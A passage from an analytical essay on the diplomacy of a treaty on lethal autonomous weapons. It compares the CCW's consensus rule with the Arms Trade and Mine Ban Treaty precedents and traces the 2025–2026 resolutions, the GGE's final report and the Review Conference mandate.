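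An Article 8 proposal would also fail if two of the 66 declined and no other parties replaced them. If the threshold is a majority of all parties, as the campaign reads it, not answering the Secretary-General's letter has the same effect as refusing, so cautious governments could defeat the proposal without opposing it in public.

The campaign's briefing does not explain how the conference would adopt a protocol, and the treaty is unclear on this point. Article 8 requires states to adopt a new protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". Delegates adopted the convention in 1980 without a vote, which suggests consensus. But according to Rosert, they did so because they could not agree on how to vote. She cites a 1995 opinion in which the UN's Office of Legal Affairs concluded that this had not created a rule and that the conference was free to choose another voting procedure. On this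 reading, consensus in the CCW is a tradition, which the parties could change by a majority decision on procedure.

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also supports adoption by vote. Under it, an international conference adopts a text by two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Opponents could still cite the wording of Article 8 and more than 40 years of practice to argue for consensus. An Article 8 conference would probably begin with a dispute over its own rules, so supporters of a protocol could not count on a vote.

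Even if they won that dispute, they would still need more votes. Rosert recommends keeping consensus as the aim, with a vote by two-thirds of the CCW's members as a last resort. Two-thirds of the 128 parties is 86, which is 20 more than had backed the GGE's text by August 2026. States outside the CCW could change the count at an Article 8 conference, since many of them favour regulation.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

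The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers of conventional weapons, is the clearest case of states overcoming a veto by moving to a vote. The General Assembly had convened the negotiations but required consensus, which allowed Iran, North Korea and Syria to block the final text in March 2013. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

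The episode supports Minor's claim that a treaty is still possible after consensus is blocked. But the Assembly's own mandate allowed the veto in 2013, and hesitant states might demand the same condition for talks on autonomous weapons.

But supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons would start from a weaker position. The Arms Trade Treaty negotiators had a finished text in 2013, and the three states that blocked it were fairly isolated. The United States voted for the treaty but never ratified it, and China, India and Russia abstained. The GGE has produced only elements of an instrument, and both Russia and the United States oppose making the rules binding. A vote can get a text adopted when most of the important states already accept it, but the Arms Trade Treaty is poor evidence that a vote would work as well against the leading military powers.

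Overriding the veto also did lasting political damage. In November 2023 Cuba complained that states had adopted the Arms Trade Treaty prematurely and without consensus, and Iran rejected calls to join it for the same reason. Syria said it would not have opposed the treaty if states had proceeded by consensus, though it was one of the three states that had prevented consensus. Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons could use the same argument for years. But the damage to general support seems limited, since the Assembly's 2025 resolution on the Arms Trade Treaty received 153 votes, almost as many as the treaty itself in 2013.

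### The Mine Ban Treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty is a closer match for what Minor proposes. When the CCW's parties could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines, supporters negotiated a ban among themselves in the Ottawa Process. They concluded the treaty in 1997, and by January 2021 it had 164 parties, according to Rosert. States can therefore write a strong treaty quickly outside the CCW and attract most of the world to it, although China, India, Russia and the United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty.

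In explanations of vote from 2023, some states gave their reasons for staying out of the treaty. India and Pakistan cited the defence of long borders, South Korea the security situation on its peninsula, and Cuba the hostility of the United States. Egypt objected that states had developed the treaty outside the UN framework and that it ignored legitimate military uses. Most of these governments objected to the ban itself, so negotiating it in another forum would probably not have persuaded them to join.

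Some states outside the treaty restrict how they use or trade mines. India has a moratorium on exporting them. Singapore stopped exporting some types in 1996 and extended the moratorium to all anti-personnel mines in 1998, a year after states concluded the treaty. These policies are consistent with Minor's view that a treaty influences non-members, but Singapore's moratorium began before the treaty existed, and governments may have had other reasons.

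India also told the committee that it had stopped producing mines that detectors cannot find, as the CCW's own protocol on mines requires. The protocol has continued to constrain a major military power that rejected the mine ban, which supports Minor's use of landmines as a case in which a separate treaty gave the CCW's discussions context without undermining them. But India and Pakistan also cite the protocol when they explain why they do not need the stricter treaty. A modest CCW agreement on autonomous weapons could likewise constrain states that reject a stricter treaty while giving them an argument for staying out of it.

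Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently withdrawn from the treaty, and Le Poidevin connects the withdrawals with threats from Russia. All but Finland had abstained on resolution 79/62 in December 2024. In *Code and Conflict*, which appeared before any of these withdrawals took effect, Minor called such moves gravely concerning. But she suggested that they might be more about signalling than practical strategy, since mines have little military value and do lasting harm to civilians.

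The withdrawals are evidence for the Dutch objection. A state that gives up a weapon may change its mind when it feels threatened by a neighbour that has kept it. That pressure could be greater with autonomous weapons. Minor can plausibly describe mines as militarily marginal, but In den Bosch told the New York consultations that many states, perhaps all, were deeply interested in some of the capabilities autonomous weapons might offer.

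Staying in the CCW would not prevent withdrawals either. A party can leave the convention or any of its protocols with a year's notice, although if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the conflict is over. Most states accepted the ban for more than 25 years, and five departures don't undo that. But the departures suggest that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be hardest to sustain among members facing an armed and hostile state outside it.

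## What states did in 2025 and 2026, and how Minor's position shifted

In December 2024 Minor urged states to start negotiating outside the CCW as soon as possible. Over the next two years, most governments that wanted a treaty tried to get one through the CCW instead. More governments joined them, but at the Review Conference in November 2026 Russia and the United States would not accept a mandate to negotiate.

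### The New York consultations

The informal consultations ordered by the General Assembly took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need*, 96 states took part, about half the UN's members. Expert panels focused on subjects that had received less attention at the CCW: human rights law, international criminal law, and the ethical, technological and security effects of the weapons. Many states, particularly from the global South, warned that autonomous weapons could spread quickly, including to armed groups, and make it easier to start a war.

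This was the kind of "comprehensive" discussion Minor had wanted, and it did not displace the GGE. Minor had also wanted states to discuss concrete rules on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, but it is less clear whether they did. Many states supported the ICRC's two-tier approach, which includes a ban on weapons that target people. But according to the campaign, the explicit calls for that ban came from campaigners.

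The attendance figure does not settle Minor's point about participation either. Every state could attend, but the campaign's account does not name the 96 that did. Since 126 UN members belong to the CCW, all 96 could have been CCW members.

The campaign asked states to meet again in New York and to pass a more ambitious resolution that autumn, with the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026.

### Resolution 80/57

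The resolution that followed was less ambitious than the campaign had hoped. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) records that the First Committee adopted the draft on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The UN General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/57 on 1 December.

The Assembly called on parties to the CCW to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". It encouraged states to hold "further exchanges" on the wider legal, ethical and security questions, but did not convene any. It also asked for more countries to join the CCW, which was In den Bosch's answer to the problem of states outside the convention. Minor wanted a different forum.

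In 2024 the Assembly asked the GGE to finish preferably by the end of 2025, but its 2025 resolution set no date. In the preamble, the Assembly noted Guterres's calls to "commence negotiations" but left out his 2026 target.

The United States had voted for the two earlier resolutions but voted against Resolution 80/57. In 2023 its delegate had objected to any process that might compete with the GGE. The new resolution created no such process and directed the work to Geneva, so that objection cannot explain the vote. The resolution's reference to future negotiations and wider American hostility to international rules on military AI are more likely reasons. Either would support Minor's view that some opponents care more about the possible result than about the forum.

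Thirty states co-sponsored the draft with Austria. They included Brazil, which dislikes parallel negotiations, and Kiribati, Tonga and Vanuatu. In New York, these three Pacific island states had a formal role that most states in their region lack in Geneva. But the draft left the next decision to the CCW's parties.

### Support for negotiations in Geneva

Forty-two countries initially joined Brazil's joint statement of September 2025, which backed negotiations on the basis of the rolling text. According to Automated Decision Research, Brazil submitted the statement to the CCW's annual meeting in November as a working paper from 44 states, and 46 states in total had joined at least one of the two versions.

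At the GGE's session in March 2026, 41 countries supported negotiations on the basis of the text, alone or through a group, 26 of them for the first time. Four more joined through an updated version of Brazil's statement at the final session, which began on 31 August. That brought the total to 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties. This total counts supporters of separate declarations made over time, and only 47 countries supported the updated statement itself.

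Some of the 76 had not explicitly supported a legally binding instrument. Support was also weaker among the countries most active in the talks than among states in general. Of the 26 countries that spoke at least five times in the formal meetings of March 2026, 13 supported a legally binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position. Across all states, the project counted 130 in favour.

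Minor's claim that states agreed on enough to start negotiating was therefore better supported than in December 2024. At that time it rested largely on similarities between national positions, whereas by September 2026 a majority of the CCW's parties had endorsed negotiations on a particular text. But Brazil's group had offered to negotiate "within the CCW". A separate process would need many of the same governments, and they had publicly committed to trying to negotiate in Geneva first.

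### Minor's article of November 2025

Minor responded to the joint statement in Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025), a signed article on the campaign's website. Minor was encouraged that the 46 states included some with a military interest in autonomous weapons and some that could be harmed most by the weapons' spread. Minor wrote that states could choose to launch negotiations at the Review Conference, but would have to deal with the CCW's long-standing difficulty in reaching consensus and newer efforts to undermine its work.

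Minor's example was the annual meeting on 12 November. The parties had struggled to find a country to chair it and had dropped the planned three-day agenda. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records that the meeting lasted 31 minutes, with delegations skipping the general debate and going straight to the final report.

Minor concluded that achieving a treaty was "ultimately more important than the forum in which negotiations are mandated" and that states should "consider all their options" for starting negotiations in 2026.

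This advice differed from that of December 2024. Six months earlier, in *Code and Conflict*, Minor had also ruled out a negotiating mandate from the CCW, but the new article presented the Review Conference as a possible starting point. It did not mention the General Assembly, although the First Committee had voted on its resolution that same month.

A change of tactics explains most of this shift. Minor was no less critical of the CCW than before, and had been flexible about the choice of forum since 2023. Minor's article came after 46 governments had said they were ready to negotiate in Geneva, and telling them they had chosen the wrong place could have weakened the coalition. If they were encouraged to try, they would either get a mandate or have a reason to look elsewhere. Minor did not give this explanation, but it is consistent with Minor's call for states to keep all their options open.

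There is also some evidence that Minor's view changed. In 2023 Minor's flexibility depended on the new process being one that a consensus rule could not block. The 2025 article does not repeat that condition. Minor may have taken it for granted, or may have come to think that a CCW mandate was worth having even with a veto. The article also gives no estimate of the chances of success, and someone who expected the Review Conference to fail could still write that states "could choose" to start there.

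Minor was also writing for an international coalition by then, so the article may partly reflect its agreed position. In its unsigned briefing of August 2026, the campaign likewise asked for a consensus mandate first.

### The GGE's final report

The GGE finished its work on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. In den Bosch later told the committee preparing the Review Conference that the group had adopted its report by consensus (United Nations transcript, 2026). *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (AFP, in Geo News, 2026) described the agreement as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

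Russia and the United States had weakened the text before accepting it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the group kept and what it removed:

| Kept | Removed or narrowed |
|---|---|
| A description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system | References to the design and development of weapons |
| A statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgement | References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability |
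| Restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law | The reference to ethical considerations |
| | The text's scope, from all international law to the laws of war alone |

In December 2024 Minor thought it highly likely that little of the useful work would survive a consensus outcome. The report only partly supports this prediction. Of the provisions Minor and Moyes had welcomed, the link between human control and compliance with the law survived, but the requirements that systems be predictable and explainable did not. Human Rights Watch does not cover the limits on targets, duration, area and scale, which matter most to Minor's idea of human control.

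Human Rights Watch still considered the final text a sufficient basis for negotiations. That suggests "little" was too strong, though the organisation also had a reason to be positive because it wanted states to agree a mandate two months later.

The cuts give stronger support to Minor's case for a wider agenda. Ethics and human rights law had been prominent in the New York consultations. In Geneva, the group removed the reference to ethics and limited the text to the laws of war. A treaty based on that text would be further from the one Minor wanted.

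The cuts also make the count of 76 supporters harder to interpret, because those states had endorsed versions of the text under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, before the final changes.

### The Review Conference

On 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Review Conference, the First Committee adopted its fourth resolution on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news* (2026) reports that 163 states voted in favour. That was seven more than in 2025 and close to the 2023 and 2024 totals. General support in New York had therefore held up, but voting for the annual resolution does not commit a government to negotiating there.

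The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Guterres sent a video message urging delegates to move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument.

Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, according to Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Rauf told Deen that the parties never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports only that Russian objections led to the cancellation of some formal meetings. In both accounts, one party disrupted the conference before delegates reached the question of a treaty.

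Reuters reported that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while Israel, Russia and the United States were among those opposed. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, presents all of these states as supporters, but JURIST describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

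### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The decisive talks took place behind closed doors. The most detailed account comes from Magnus Løvold, a campaigner who reported from Geneva. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed mandate changed:

| Stage | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
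| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | First a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
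| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By 2:00, supporters of a treaty had given up the commitment to a binding result. Russia still objected, reportedly to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and neither appeared in the final text. Løvold also heard that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations.

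Løvold wants a treaty, and parts of this account are second-hand, but Rauf gives the same final wording and also says that Russia insisted on dropping the prohibitions and restrictions. Reuters confirms that negotiators spent hours on a handful of words and that Russia's opposition weakened the outcome. The evidence for Russia's role is therefore good, but Løvold is the only source for the exact order of the drafts.

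The GGE will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. JURIST reports that the group will then recommend whether the parties should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Russia or the United States could still block a protocol at that point.

The parties had already used the word "elaborate" in 2021, when they asked the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The 2023 mandate moved on to elements of an instrument, and the 2026 mandate is for an instrument itself. None of the three was a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

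That progression is the best argument against Minor's prediction of endlessly renewed discussions. The new mandate has an end date and calls for more than another exchange of views. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, described it as a mandate to begin drafting and a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Even so, the result is closer to what Minor expected than to what the treaty's supporters asked for, because the parties extended the work for two years, kept the veto and postponed the decision on legal force.

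States also missed Guterres's 2026 target for a treaty. They had not opened negotiations on one, and the new mandate alone runs two years past that date.

### After the conference

A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that the result was "disappointing" but "could have been much worse". The ICRC regretted the lack of agreement on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, warned that the delay put civilians at risk. No signed comment by Minor on the outcome has been found, so it is unclear whether Minor now thinks states should leave the CCW at once or use the new mandate first.

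Others have drawn the conclusion Minor reached in 2024. Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people would now have to pursue rules elsewhere. According to Reuters, some observers and former military officials also think states should be prepared to consider a new process outside the current framework. Governments would have to start such a process, and these views do not come from governments.

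Rauf told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to go outside the CCW if it stayed blocked. Rauf said that whether they launched standalone negotiations, like the Oslo Process that produced the cluster munitions treaty, would depend on political will and the results of the work in 2027 and 2028. Governments that wait for those results will be doing what Minor advised against in 2024, when they were waiting for the 2026 Review Conference.
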